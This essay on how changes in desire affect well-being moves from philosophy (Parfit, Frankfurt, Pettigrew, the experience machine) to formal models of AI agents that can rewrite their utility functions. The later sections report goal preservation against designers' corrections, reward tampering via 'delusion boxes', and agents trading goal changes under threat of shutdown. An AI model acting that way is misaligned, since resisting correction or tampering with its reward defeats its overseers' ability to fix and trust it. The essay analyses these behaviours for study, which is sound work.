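Another defence is to require coherence among a person's desires. For example, someone should not desire both a thing and its opposite, or desire a thing while wishing she did not. On this view, a change is rational if it removes such conflicts and develops the desires she already has. Even if her new desires fit together perfectly, the desire machine fails this test because it replaces most of her desires at once.

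Forrester objects that when we revise our beliefs to make them coherent, observation supplies new information about the world, but it is unclear what would do this for desires. Dorsey suggests that the judgements people make about a life from having lived it could do so. Forrester replies that someone who has been through the desire machine would judge her life to be excellent, and that each person has only one life to judge.

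Forrester also argues that coherence is the wrong test in other cases. A person with no desires has no conflicts among them, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires. An adult's desires are not a coherent extension of those she had at five, yet the change is appropriate. One could reply that she got there through many small steps, each of which made sense at the time, but a series of such steps might also lead someone to want everything that happens.

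Coherence may give a reason not to enter the machine, but it does not show that life afterward is worse. If satisfied desires are all that make a life good, someone who had lived that way from birth would be very well off.

Forrester's own solution is that desires can fit their objects or fail to. Fear is fitting when something could harm you, and belief is fitting when it is true. He thinks that desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting when the object really is good for that person to desire. Dog food may be a fitting object of desire for a dog but not for its owner. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction contributes to well-being:

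well-being = the sum, over satisfied desires, of each desire's fittingness

Suppose a person has four satisfied desires, each with a fittingness of 0.8, so her well-being is 3.2. The machine leaves her with ten satisfied desires, most of them for injustice or for things to stay as they are, with an average fittingness of 0.1. Her well-being falls to 1.

The result depends on how many desires the machine creates. If it created 100 such desires, her well-being would be 10, and the machine would be good for her after all. Forrester allows unfitting desires to add something to well-being, though he says desires for injustice could not. Many good things also happen in the world, and she would now desire those too.

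Counting only desires about a person's own life would help. Parfit recommends this kind of limit because it is implausible that a person's life goes better when a stranger they once felt sorry for recovers without their knowing. But the desires that organize a life, such as desires for friendship or worthwhile work, should probably also count for more in Forrester's sum than many small ones.

Forrester accepts that the solution also gives up the idea that a person's good depends only on what she desires. Someone choosing between two ways of life then needs to know which desires are fitting, but that may be what she is unsure about.

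### Pleasure and the experience machine

The pleasure standard avoids choosing between earlier and later desires. Its main premise is that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. If so, a change in desire is good for her when it increases her pleasure over her lifetime.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug into a machine that could simulate any experience we wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people think plugging in would not be good for them, even if it gave them more pleasure than their ordinary lives. The experience machine simulates a world that matches a person's desires, while the desire machine changes her desires to match the real world. Both increase pleasure, so a hedonist has to recommend both.

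What people say about the experience machine is imperfect evidence. A commenter on the 2011 essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* cited the pull of the game *World of Warcraft* and predicted that a real machine would attract so many people that the streets would be empty. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, and many preferred to stay. Some of our reluctance to plug in may therefore be a preference for the life we already have.

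But people also give reasons for refusing artificial pleasure. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would refuse a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, because he values the discovery as well as the joy. He thinks the experience matters too, since he would not value beautiful pictures on a screen that nobody ever saw. Parfit mentions that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he preferred to think clearly in torment, which was probably a mistake by the pleasure standard.

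*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* adds an argument from neuroscience:

1. If people and animals pursued only pleasure, they would work harder for a thing only when they expected more pleasure from it.
2. Raising dopamine makes them work harder for a reward without making them enjoy it more.
3. So they do not pursue only pleasure.

The essay relies on dopamine experiments and on the rats that wanted salt before they had ever enjoyed it. The dopamine experiments show that an animal's pursuit of a reward can fail to match its pleasure when the reward arrives, but the animal might still mistakenly expect pleasure. The rats' pursuit of salt is better evidence against that explanation. So is the cocaine user who searches for granules he knows are not cocaine, since he has no reason to expect pleasure from them.

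Some neuroscientists interpret the separation of wanting and liking differently. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, holds that when genes or learning make something a reward, this explains both why an animal works to get it and why the animal feels emotion on receiving it. That could explain why wanting and liking usually go together, but it does not show that the animal works for the sake of the emotion.

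Even if the argument succeeds, it weakens the pleasure standard less than the essay's title suggests. It mainly concerns the pull that dopamine produces, and a person could feel such pulls while her considered desires were all for pleasure. Pleasure could also be the only thing good for us even if we pursue other things. A hedonist might say that the cocaine user's search shows how badly wanting can mislead people about their own good. So the experience machine and Freud's choice are better objections to the pleasure standard.

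### Endorsement and two addicts

A person can have second-order desires, which are desires about her own desires. The endorsement standard gives these priority over first-order desires, such as a desire for a drink. The argument is that when a person approves of a desire, she has made a judgment about it, whereas an urge can arise without her judgment. If what is good for her depends on her judgments, a change is good when it gives her desires she approves of or removes desires she doesn't approve of.

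In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stop taking it, and he wants to act on the desire to stop. He struggles against his craving and feels defeated by it. The willing addict is content to crave the drug, and if the craving faded he would try to restore it.

By the endorsement standard, the unwilling addict should therefore accept a treatment for craving, but the willing addict need not. Both could want and like the drug equally, so a researcher who measured only wanting and liking could not predict which of them should accept treatment by this standard.

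The endorsement standard needs to explain why a second-order desire should have more authority than a first-order one. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. The second-order desire may also be the one that needs correcting. A woman whose family taught her to be ashamed of loving women might wish she didn't love them, but losing that love would not obviously be good for her.

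Adding a third-order desire does not help, since we can ask the same question about it. Frankfurt answered that the series can end when a person commits herself decisively to a desire. This explains how someone can stop questioning her desires, but it does not show that her commitment is right, since a fanatic can be just as decisive.

Watson instead gave authority to a person's judgement of what is worth having. On his view, the unwilling addict has reason to lose his craving because he judges that life without the drug would be better. This makes considered desires more important than second-order desires as such. It also lets the woman question her shame by asking whether there is anything wrong with her love. But her judgement can be mistaken too, and then we may need something like Forrester's fitting desires to explain why.

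The endorsement standard also requires a choice between earlier and later endorsement, because a change can alter what a person approves of. Someone who came out of the desire machine would desire everything that happened, including her own contentment, so she would endorse the change. But if only earlier endorsement counts, a narrow-minded person could never have reason to accept a change that would broaden her mind.

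### Parfit's harmless drug

Parfit imagines offering someone an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of her life she would wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection. The desire would not hurt unless she failed to satisfy it within an hour, and he would give her ample supplies. The injection would be neither pleasant nor painful, and she would spend her days as she does now.

Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 9, and her regret at being addicted has a strength of 2. If we add up her satisfied desires and subtract her frustrated ones, each day of addiction improves her life by 7. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug benefits her at all. He proposes counting only global preferences, which are preferences about her whole life, or about part of it considered as a whole. Her global preferences would be not to become addicted and, once addicted, to be cured.

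| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier desires | Refuse | She prefers not to become addicted |
| Later desires, added up | Accept | Her satisfied morning desires outweigh her regret |
| Later desires about her life as a whole | Refuse | She would still prefer not to be addicted |
| Pleasure | Indifferent | The desire and the injection are neither pleasant nor painful |
| Endorsement | Refuse | She does not approve of having the desire |

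The drug causes a one-sided change, because it creates a strong wanting and no liking. She gives up no other pleasure to take it, so the pleasure lost through decoupling, measured as in the example of music and scrolling, is zero. If she should still refuse the drug, pleasure can't be the whole reason. The inconvenience of always carrying a supply might be the rest, though it seems too small to explain why people would dislike the offer.

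We could try to reach the same verdict by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because someone in great pain strongly wants it to end and would also prefer not to have that desire. Ignoring the desire would imply that her pain is not bad for her. This objection applies to a theory that counts only endorsed desires towards well-being, but not to judging a change by whether she approves of it, since she would certainly approve of losing the pain.

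Another option is to ask what kind of desire the drug creates. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that this difference matters to well-being. If the morning desire only disposes her to pursue the syringe, satisfying it may not benefit her. But the desire would be harder to dismiss this way if the drug made the syringe powerfully attractive, and the laboratory evidence suggests that wanting something often makes it attractive.

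Parfit's appeal to global preferences works in his example because the drug leaves the person's preference against addiction unchanged. If the drug also made her delighted to be addicted, her global preferences would favour refusing before the injection and addiction afterwards. She would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's interest in this problem came partly from struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might make him value time with the child above time with friends. He proposes that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She gives each self a weight, then values each outcome at the weighted average of the values her selves give it. When she is unsure what will happen, she combines these averages with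 her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Her past and present selves value a police career at 2, but if she joins the police, her future self will value it at 18. All her selves would value the conservation career at 6. If w is the weight of her future self as a police officer, then:

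value of joining the police = 2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w = 2 + 16w

This exceeds 6 when w is greater than 1/4. If past, present and future count equally, joining the police scores about 7.3, so she should join. If her future self gets a fifth of the weight, joining scores 5.2, so she should choose conservation. The earlier-desire standard corresponds to w = 0 and the later-desire standard to w = 1.

Equal weights can have disturbing results. Someone in an oppressive society might either work to make it slightly less oppressive or learn to approve of it. If she would end up approving strongly enough, equal weights favour learning to approve. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from our present values. He also gives reasons to care less about selves distant in time and to give weight to past selves who made sacrifices for us.

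This helps against the desire machine, but a small weight may not be enough. Suppose all of a person's selves value an ordinary life at 6, while her present self values life after the machine at 0 and her later self values it at 100. The weighted total then favors the machine if the later self has a weight above 0.06. Pettigrew replies to a similar problem that a self with more extreme values is also further from the present one, so its weight falls as its enthusiasm grows. But if the weight falls more slowly than the enthusiasm grows, the total still favors the machine when the later self is enthusiastic enough.

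Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's proposal gives limited practical guidance because it leaves the weights for a person's values at different times so open. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can commit to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he expects to want the money back when he retires. Giving closer values more weight favours the commitment.

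Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend that tenth on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity later. The same reasoning now favours the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's framework allows this but does not require it.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew says that we must give some weight to future selves our decisions affect and to past selves we owe a debt, but he agrees that this doesn't determine the exact weights. The proposal also assumes that we can compare how strongly different selves value things on a common scale. Still, it shows which facts would settle Aneri's choice and that she can reasonably reject both extreme weights.

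### Whether attachments are replaceable

If a future self's satisfaction can outweigh a present self's objection, a person's deepest attachments seem replaceable. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined that he was married to Sam, cared about his family and friends, and was devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace these desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. John Rawls objected to theories that would treat us as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for a more satisfying life.

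Some philosophers respond that we have reason to satisfy the desires people have or will have anyway, but no reason to create new desires just to satisfy them. The pleasure of watching television would then give Arneson no reason to take the pill, because he will care about it only if he takes the pill. He has a reason to stay with Sam, whom he loves now. This view also explains what is wrong with the desire machine and with Parfit's drug.

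But this view has trouble with welcome changes. Parents encourage children to develop new interests, and few people think everyone should marry the first person they fall in love with. Defenders can say that a child who learns the violin already cares about enjoying herself or is already disposed to enjoy music, so learning it serves something she has now. That is plausible if she takes to the violin at once, but less so for someone whose new interest comes from years of living among people who share it, as Aneri's liking for police work would.

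A compromise is to count new desires but require a larger gain to justify giving up an attachment. One reason is that the more a change alters someone's values, the less the person who benefits is the same person who chose it. On this view, a small increase in satisfaction would not justify Arneson in forgetting Sam, but an enormous one might. Someone who thinks no increase could justify it would have to treat the attachment itself as valuable, apart from the satisfaction it gives him.

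## Formal models of agents that can rewrite their own goals

An artificial agent that can edit its own program could also edit its utility function, which it uses to score outcomes when choosing actions. A chess program that scores a win as 1 and any other result as 0 could change the function to score every result as 1. Whether an agent makes such a change depends on whether it judges the future by its current function or the edited one, and on whether it foresees how the change would alter its later actions.

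### Why an agent might protect its goals

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His argument has four steps:

1. An agent chooses whatever has the highest expected score under its present utility function.
2. If it changes the function, its later actions will serve the new one.
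3. Actions that serve a different function usually score lower under the present one.
4. So the agent will usually reject the change.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and would then destroy the books it used to protect. A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes a chess robot that resists attempts to make it play checkers as well, because it predicts that it would then play less chess. That prediction is enough to make the robot resist, even if it has no fear of change or attachment to its identity.

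The argument assumes that advanced systems have utility functions. Omohundro defends this by arguing that agents without consistent preferences waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will spend one unit of resources on each move to a city it prefers. After three moves it is back where it started, with three fewer units. Omohundro expects an agent that can inspect its own program to look for such weaknesses and remove them, as long as this does not take too many resources. This gives a capable agent a reason to become more consistent, but a weakness that nobody exploits might not be worth fixing.

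Omohundro also allows some exceptions. An agent's score might depend on the function itself. For example, if the score depended on how long the stored function stayed at zero, the agent would set it to zero. An agent short of memory might delete a part of its function that it never expects to use. He thinks both cases are unlikely. More importantly, an agent might gain from changing its function if other agents can see the change.

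### Three agents and a chess game

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form. In its model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of utility function for the next step. The agent can always keep its current function. Utility functions give scores from 0 to 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

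They define three agents by how each one values an action:

hedonistic: u(new) + γ × V(old way of choosing)

ignorant: u(old) + γ × V(old way of choosing)

realistic: u(old) + γ × V(new way of choosing)

Here u is the score for the current step under the old or new function, and V is the expected value of everything that follows, calculated by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its current function but overlooks that a rewrite will change how it acts. The realistic agent uses its current function and foresees this change in its behavior.

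Suppose a chess agent has a 0.8 chance of winning its next game. Before the game, it can rewrite its utility function to a constant 1. If it did, it would stop trying, and its chance of winning would fall to 0.1.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of rewriting it | Choice | Actual chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Rewrites | 0.1 |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either | 0.8 or 0.1 |
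| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | Refuses | 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent in effect follows the later-desire standard, and the realistic agent follows the earlier-desire standard. The ignorant agent also judges by its present function, but it makes a wrong prediction.

### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each one does. They also assume that rewriting does not directly affect the agent's score or observations, so a rewrite matters only through the function the agent will use and the actions it will take.

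They prove that the hedonistic agent can do no better than follow a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) that always sets its utility to 1. The agent then gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the total is 10, while winning 80% of its games would give the chess agent only 8. An agent certain to win every game would also get 10, so it would have no reason to rewrite its utility. The result still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly foresees how it will play after the rewrite, because it will score those games as 1 however badly they go.

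In the worst case, the rewritten agent would try only to survive and keep collecting its perfect score, and might be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues do not work out when each would happen.

The ignorant agent provably assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification, under the further assumption that a policy's actions do not depend on past modifications. The agent has no reason either to rewrite its function or to avoid rewriting it. If the chess agent tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to rewrite, its chance of getting through ten games without a rewrite is less than one in a thousand.

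The realistic agent is safer. If its first policy is the best one by the realistic measure, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to its original utility function. Suppose a new program would play as well as the old one except after an opening that has a 1% chance of occurring, when its chance of winning would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. Its overall chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.797, so the agent rejects the program. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so any flaw that could show up in play lowers the program's value. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

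The theorem allows some rewrites. The agent can adopt a faster program that plays equally well, or halve all its scores, since this leaves their order unchanged. It can also adopt a program that would play badly in positions it will never reach. The agent therefore preserves the behavior its function leads to, but may change the function itself.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is almost tautological that realistic agents perform well, because they measure performance by the original utility function, which is also what the realistic agent maximizes. The hedonistic agent performs perfectly when measured by the utility function it has after rewriting. A designer can therefore use the theorem to build an agent that keeps pursuing its original goal, but the theorem does not prove that the original goal is the right one to judge by.

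Keeping the original goal can also be a problem. If the designers made a mistake in the function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove useful features of its own design. Suppose its designers make it try an unfamiliar opening in one game out of ten, to help it learn, and it expects to win 60% of those games and 80% of the others. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, so it has reason to remove the feature and raise its chance to 0.8.

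Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A chess program that improves with practice still follows one fixed rule for turning experience into moves. But if designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns what they value, a realistic agent will want to stop the learning and keep its current function.

### Tampering with the reward

A realistic agent can refuse to rewrite its utility function and still cheat. In reinforcement learning, the utility is usually the reward signal, the number the agent receives after acting. Suppose the chess agent can make the program that reports results always report a win. Under its current utility function, tampering gives it 1 and honest play gives it 0.8, so it tampers. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover this case, because the function stays the same and only its input changes.

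Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the problem with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes. Hibbard sets out their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box works. If the agent would earn 0.8 by ignoring the box when it exists, ignoring it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), because no reward can exceed 1. Using the box is therefore certain to be worth more to the agent once P is above about 0.83, and the agent can become that confident by exploring.

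Omohundro's solution is to define the goal by what happens in the world. An agent told to maximize the number in its win counter can increase the number directly, but an agent told to win games gains nothing by doing so. An agent knows the world only through its observations, so Hibbard proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first uses its actions and observations to build a model of its surroundings, then scores the state of the world that the model describes.

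In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent can see a switch that takes a random setting every four steps. The agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts the setting, and it can replace what it sees with an image of its choice. It learns that the real switch is separate from the image, because the old setting reappears when it removes the image. If it watches the switch, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining step, averaging 0.875. If it deludes itself, it has to guess and averages 0.5. An agent whose score depended on its observations could get 1 every time by making the image match its guess, but Hibbard's agent is scored on the real switch, so it does better by watching it.

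Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. In both, the agent needs accurate observations to act well. He notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations, though deluding itself would not raise its score either. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has built its model. If the goal is a particular person's health, the agent must later find the part of its model that represents that person, and it might fail to find it or pick the wrong part.

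Before Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard proved that an agent won't rewrite its utility function. His proof applies to other utility functions as well as model-based ones. It assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that its environment can't read or alter its program, and that it changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues observe that even an ignorant agent satisfies this result. The ignorant chess agent values both options at 0.8, so requiring a definite gain would stop it from rewriting, even though it doesn't understand the danger. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues doesn't need this requirement.

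### When others can see an agent's goals

Both proofs assume that nothing else reacts when an agent rewrites its utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) drop that assumption in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They give three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an agent would want to change its function: it expects to score higher on its old function if it changes, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its function.

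One of their examples is a game in which a person called Alice can be nice or mean to the agent. Suppose the agent gains 5 if Alice is nice, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its gain by 2. Once she has been nice, the agent does better by keeping the reward (5) than by giving it to her (3). Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets 0.

Now suppose the agent adds to its utility function a penalty of 4 for breaking promises, and Alice can see the change. Breaking the promise would now score 1 and keeping it 3, so she trusts the agent and is nice. The agent pays the reward and ends up with 3 by its old function instead of 0. A realistic agent should make this change, since it judges the change by the function it has beforehand.

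Goal preservation then helps make the promise credible. After Alice has been nice, the agent judges any further rewrite by its new function, so it has a reason not to remove the penalty to cheat her. However, Alice has to be sure the change is real. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that suspects its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore its old goals, and Alice could suspect the same of the agent.

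They expect the amount of change to depend on the agent's surroundings. An agent far more powerful than everyone else does not need to please them. One with a few powerful neighbours might modify its goals somewhat, while one among many fierce competitors might give up nearly all of its original goal to survive. This last prediction goes furthest beyond the example with Alice. It depends on competitors being able to read one another's goals, although each would benefit from faking its own.

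A threat, like an offer, can lead an agent to change its goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that an agent facing destruction would accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones. If the chess robot's owner will switch it off unless it also plays checkers, it wins no more chess games if it refuses. If it accepts and plays chess half the time, it can expect 0.4 chess wins per game played.

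### Counterparts of wanting and liking

An agent that simply maximizes utility has no distinction between wanting and liking, because the same function determines what it pursues and how it scores what it gets. It can be disappointed when it expects to win and loses, but this is an error of prediction. If its beliefs are accurate, it never pursues an option with a lower expected score than another available option.

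The reward a reinforcement learner receives can differ from the value it has learned to expect. Suppose an agent always chooses the activity with the higher learned value, and each try moves that value a fifth of the way towards the reward. It has learned to value one activity at 4 and another at 3. If the reward for the first falls to 1, the agent chooses it twice more, lowering its learned value to 3.4 and then 2.92, before switching to the second. Rats that keep pressing a lever for sugar they no longer like behave similarly.

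A fault in the learning process can make the difference permanent. Suppose an activity gives a reward of 3, but a fault adds 1 to every correction the agent makes to the activity's learned value. The learned value settles at 4, because the added 1 then cancels the gap between the reward and the learned value. The agent will keep choosing this activity over another whose reward and learned value are both 3.5, so it gets 0.5 less reward each time, however much it practices.

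An agent can also fail to pursue something that would give it a high reward. If it has never tampered with its reward signal, its learned value for tampering may be 0, even though tampering would give it a reward of 1. It would have to try tampering eight times before that value exceeded the 0.8 it expects from chess. Such a learner might therefore never start tampering, whereas an agent that planned ahead to maximize reward would tamper as soon as it worked out how.

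These examples support calling the learned value "wanting" and the reward "liking", because the learned value guides pursuit, the reward comes with success, and either can be high while the other is low. Neuroscientists also use the same equations to describe animals. The agent doesn't have to feel anything for these terms to apply, since even an animal's liking, as Berridge and Robinson define it, need not be conscious.

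Learned values are only partly like wanting. A rat short of sodium is drawn to a salt lever before it has tasted salt in that state, but the simple learner's values change only after it has acted and received a reward. In other designs, learned values only help to train a separate rule for choosing actions, so they do not drive pursuit directly. A learned value is also a prediction, and people can predict a reward without being motivated to pursue it.

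The comparison with liking is weaker still. Neuroscientists disagree about which term in the equations represents liking. Zhang and colleagues use r, while Dayan uses φ. The reward may also not be a state of the agent. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that a language model need not represent its reward, because during training the reward comes from outside the model and changes its internal settings directly. A rat's liking, by contrast, is a response in the rat that affects its facial expressions and paw movements as well as what it learns.

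It is reasonable to call a learned value "wanting" when it directly drives choice, as long as this doesn't imply that it works exactly as wanting does in a rat. Calling the reward "liking" is misleading unless the agent also has an internal response to getting things, separate from its tendency to pursue them.

### Preference and pleasure in language models

Williams asks whether language models have such a response. He studies functional valence, meaning internal states that do what pleasant and unpleasant states do in animals, whether or not the model feels them. He warns against inferring valence from preferences, partly because wanting and liking can occur separately in mammals.

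There is good evidence that language models have preferences, meaning stable tendencies to choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious tasks, and more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. But a choice between tasks does not show how hard a model will work to get what it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests this by keeping a writing task the same and changing only whether success leads to an outcome the model ranks high or low. As its title indicates, a preferred outcome does not always act as an incentive.

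Williams also describes experiments by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that tracked how much a model preferred a task. Strengthening the pattern could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. The pattern is closer to wanting than to liking, because it concerns a choice the model has yet to make. The evidence is mixed, because the method had no effect in a larger model and removing the pattern barely changed ordinary choices.

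The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* comes closer to measuring liking. According to Williams, the researchers showed each of 56 models pairs of conversations, presented as ones it had taken part in, and asked which had made it happier. Models also rated single conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, and they agreed better in more capable models. When models could end a conversation, they were more likely to end the kinds they tended to rank low.

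Williams does not think this establishes functional valence. The question about happiness presupposes that the model can be happy, and may lead it to play the part of someone who is. A model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both end conversations about them and report that those conversations made it sad. The tendency to end low-ranked conversations was also much weaker in some models than in others. The Center for AI Safety reports that it can train inputs it calls "euphorics", which raise its measures of wellbeing without harming a model's abilities. If Williams is right, these inputs might change what a model reports or prefers without changing anything like pleasure.

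In another experiment that Williams reviews, Han and colleagues trained a small model to find rewarding squares in a maze and avoid harmful ones. They found an internal pattern that tracked success, both in the maze and on unrelated tasks such as mathematics problems. Shifting the pattern towards failure made the model less confident and more likely to doubt its own reasoning. They interpret the pattern as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. Williams replies that a calm chess player can track who is winning without feeling pleasure or displeasure. He also finds no evidence that the model uses the pattern to learn what to pursue later, as it might if the pattern acted like an internal reward.

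Other researchers also distinguish preference from welfare. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what models say they prefer with what they choose, and uses a separate questionnaire for welfare. It acknowledges that its results do not directly establish that models have welfare. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic about measuring welfare-like states that influence behaviour. They propose checking whether several measures agree, and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For models trained to have a different level of functional welfare, they would also check whether they still differ from the original model when both receive the same conversation history.

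These checks could show that a state is real and affects behaviour, but a strong preference might pass them too. To separate wanting from liking, researchers could strengthen the pattern that Gilg and colleagues found and test whether the model's response to completing the task changes along with its choice. They would need to measure that response without relying on the model's choices or on questions about happiness, much as the taste reactivity test does not rely on whether a rat seeks out sugar.

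## Which changes to accept and which to refuse

In the earlier example, an agent with a free hour scored music at 6 and scrolling at 4 for both wanting and liking. One change raised both scores for scrolling to 7. The other raised wanting to 7 but lowered liking to 3. The agent scrolls after either change, and the table compares that hour with the hour of music it gives up.

| Standard | Coupled change (7, 7) | Decoupled change (7, 3) |
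|---|---|---|
| Earlier desires | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Later desires | 7 − 6 = +1 | 7 − 6 = +1 |
| Pleasure | 7 − 6 = +1 | 3 − 6 = −3 |

The agent should refuse both changes if it judges them by its earlier desires, and accept both if it judges them by its later desires. Neither standard distinguishes the two changes, because wanting rises equally in each. Only the third standard, pleasure, distinguishes them, because it counts liking separately from wanting.

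In the table, wanting means the strength of a desire. An agent might also have a considered desire to enjoy its evenings, and could then refuse the decoupled change because of its earlier desires. But liking would then affect the decision again, as one of the things the agent desires.

Endorsement does not produce a number, and it need not match any of the three. An agent that approves of being drawn only to things it enjoys would accept the coupled change and refuse the decoupled one. An agent that considers scrolling a waste of an evening, even if pleasant, would refuse both. Scott Alexander treats approval as a third factor beside wanting and liking, and gives an everyday example of each of the eight combinations. In one, he plays disc golf every day and misses it badly when he can't, but mostly feels stressed and angry while playing. He still approves of it because he needs the exercise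 and it gives him time with his family.

The verdicts below are inferences from the evidence and arguments above, not experimental findings, and none of the cited authors defends them as a set.

### A stronger pull without more pleasure

The argument for refusing a decoupled rise in wanting has four premises:

1. An agent usually does what it wants most.
2. Before the change, it wanted its options in proportion to how good they were for it, counting both pleasure and anything else it valued on reflection.
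3. The change makes it want one option more without making that option any better.
4. A stronger desire is not worth having for its own sake.

The agent has no reason to accept the change. If the change alters what the agent does, the agent gives up its best option for one that is no better and probably worse. Otherwise, the agent gains nothing and may have to keep resisting a new urge.

The first premise has exceptions because habits can make people do things they don't want to do, but a stronger pull would rarely help. Some people would reject the fourth premise because they value passion even when it brings them no pleasure. The second premise is the most doubtful because people often want good things too little.

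*Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, also by Alexander, gives the example of a great novel and a book of one-line jokes. The jokes are funny at once, but the novel takes a few pages to get into, so a reader may keep picking up the jokes even though she knows she would enjoy the novel more. Suppose her wanting is 4 for the novel and 5 for the jokes, while her liking is 8 for the novel and 5 for the jokes. Raising her wanting for the novel to 6, a one-sided change, would lead her to choose the novel and increase her pleasure from 5 to 8.

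Exercise and unpleasant duties are different, because doing more of them may reduce a person's pleasure. Suppose someone's wanting and liking are both 3 for an evening run and both 5 for watching television. She also judges that the run does her health 5 units of good, which brings its total value to her to 8. If a change raised her wanting for the run to 6, she would run instead of watching television, losing 2 units of pleasure but gaining 3 units of value overall. By the pleasure standard, this change makes her worse off. She has reason to accept it only if her considered desire for health should also count.

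She could also raise her wanting too far. Suppose she wants and likes an evening with friends at 9, and considers it worth 9. If she wanted the run at 10, she would choose it over the better evening. She should raise her wanting for the run to about 8, which is what the run is worth to her.

This exception is easy to abuse, because people can find reasons to value what they already crave. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* asks whether someone who hates every second at the slot machines, but stays for fear of missing the jackpot, is an addict or a person who enjoys jackpots and will do what it takes to win one. He could sincerely give the second answer and still be wrong. It would help to ask what he thought of slot machines before he started craving them.

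The reader neglects the novel because it is slow to start, so a simpler remedy may be to leave it open on the sofa and put the jokes in another room. A drug that made her want the novel more might also make her want other things, as the new urges of some medicated Parkinson's patients suggest.

### The danger of a contented agent

Coupled changes may seem safer, since the agent enjoys what it now pursues. But if an agent wants to protect its present goals, there is an argument that they are more dangerous:

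1. An agent is more likely to question a change that disappoints it.
2. After a decoupled rise in wanting, it keeps pursuing something it doesn't much enjoy, which is a disappointment it can notice.
3. After a coupled rise, its pursuits satisfy it, so it has nothing to complain about and no reason to go back.
4. So if both changes take the agent equally far from its earlier goals, it is less likely to return to them after the coupled one.

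An extreme case comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses in *Complex Novelty*. Peer, a character who lives as software, has his mind controlled by a program that gives him a new vocation at random intervals, which he then finds completely absorbing. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, he proved new results in mathematics, wrote more than 300 comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years.

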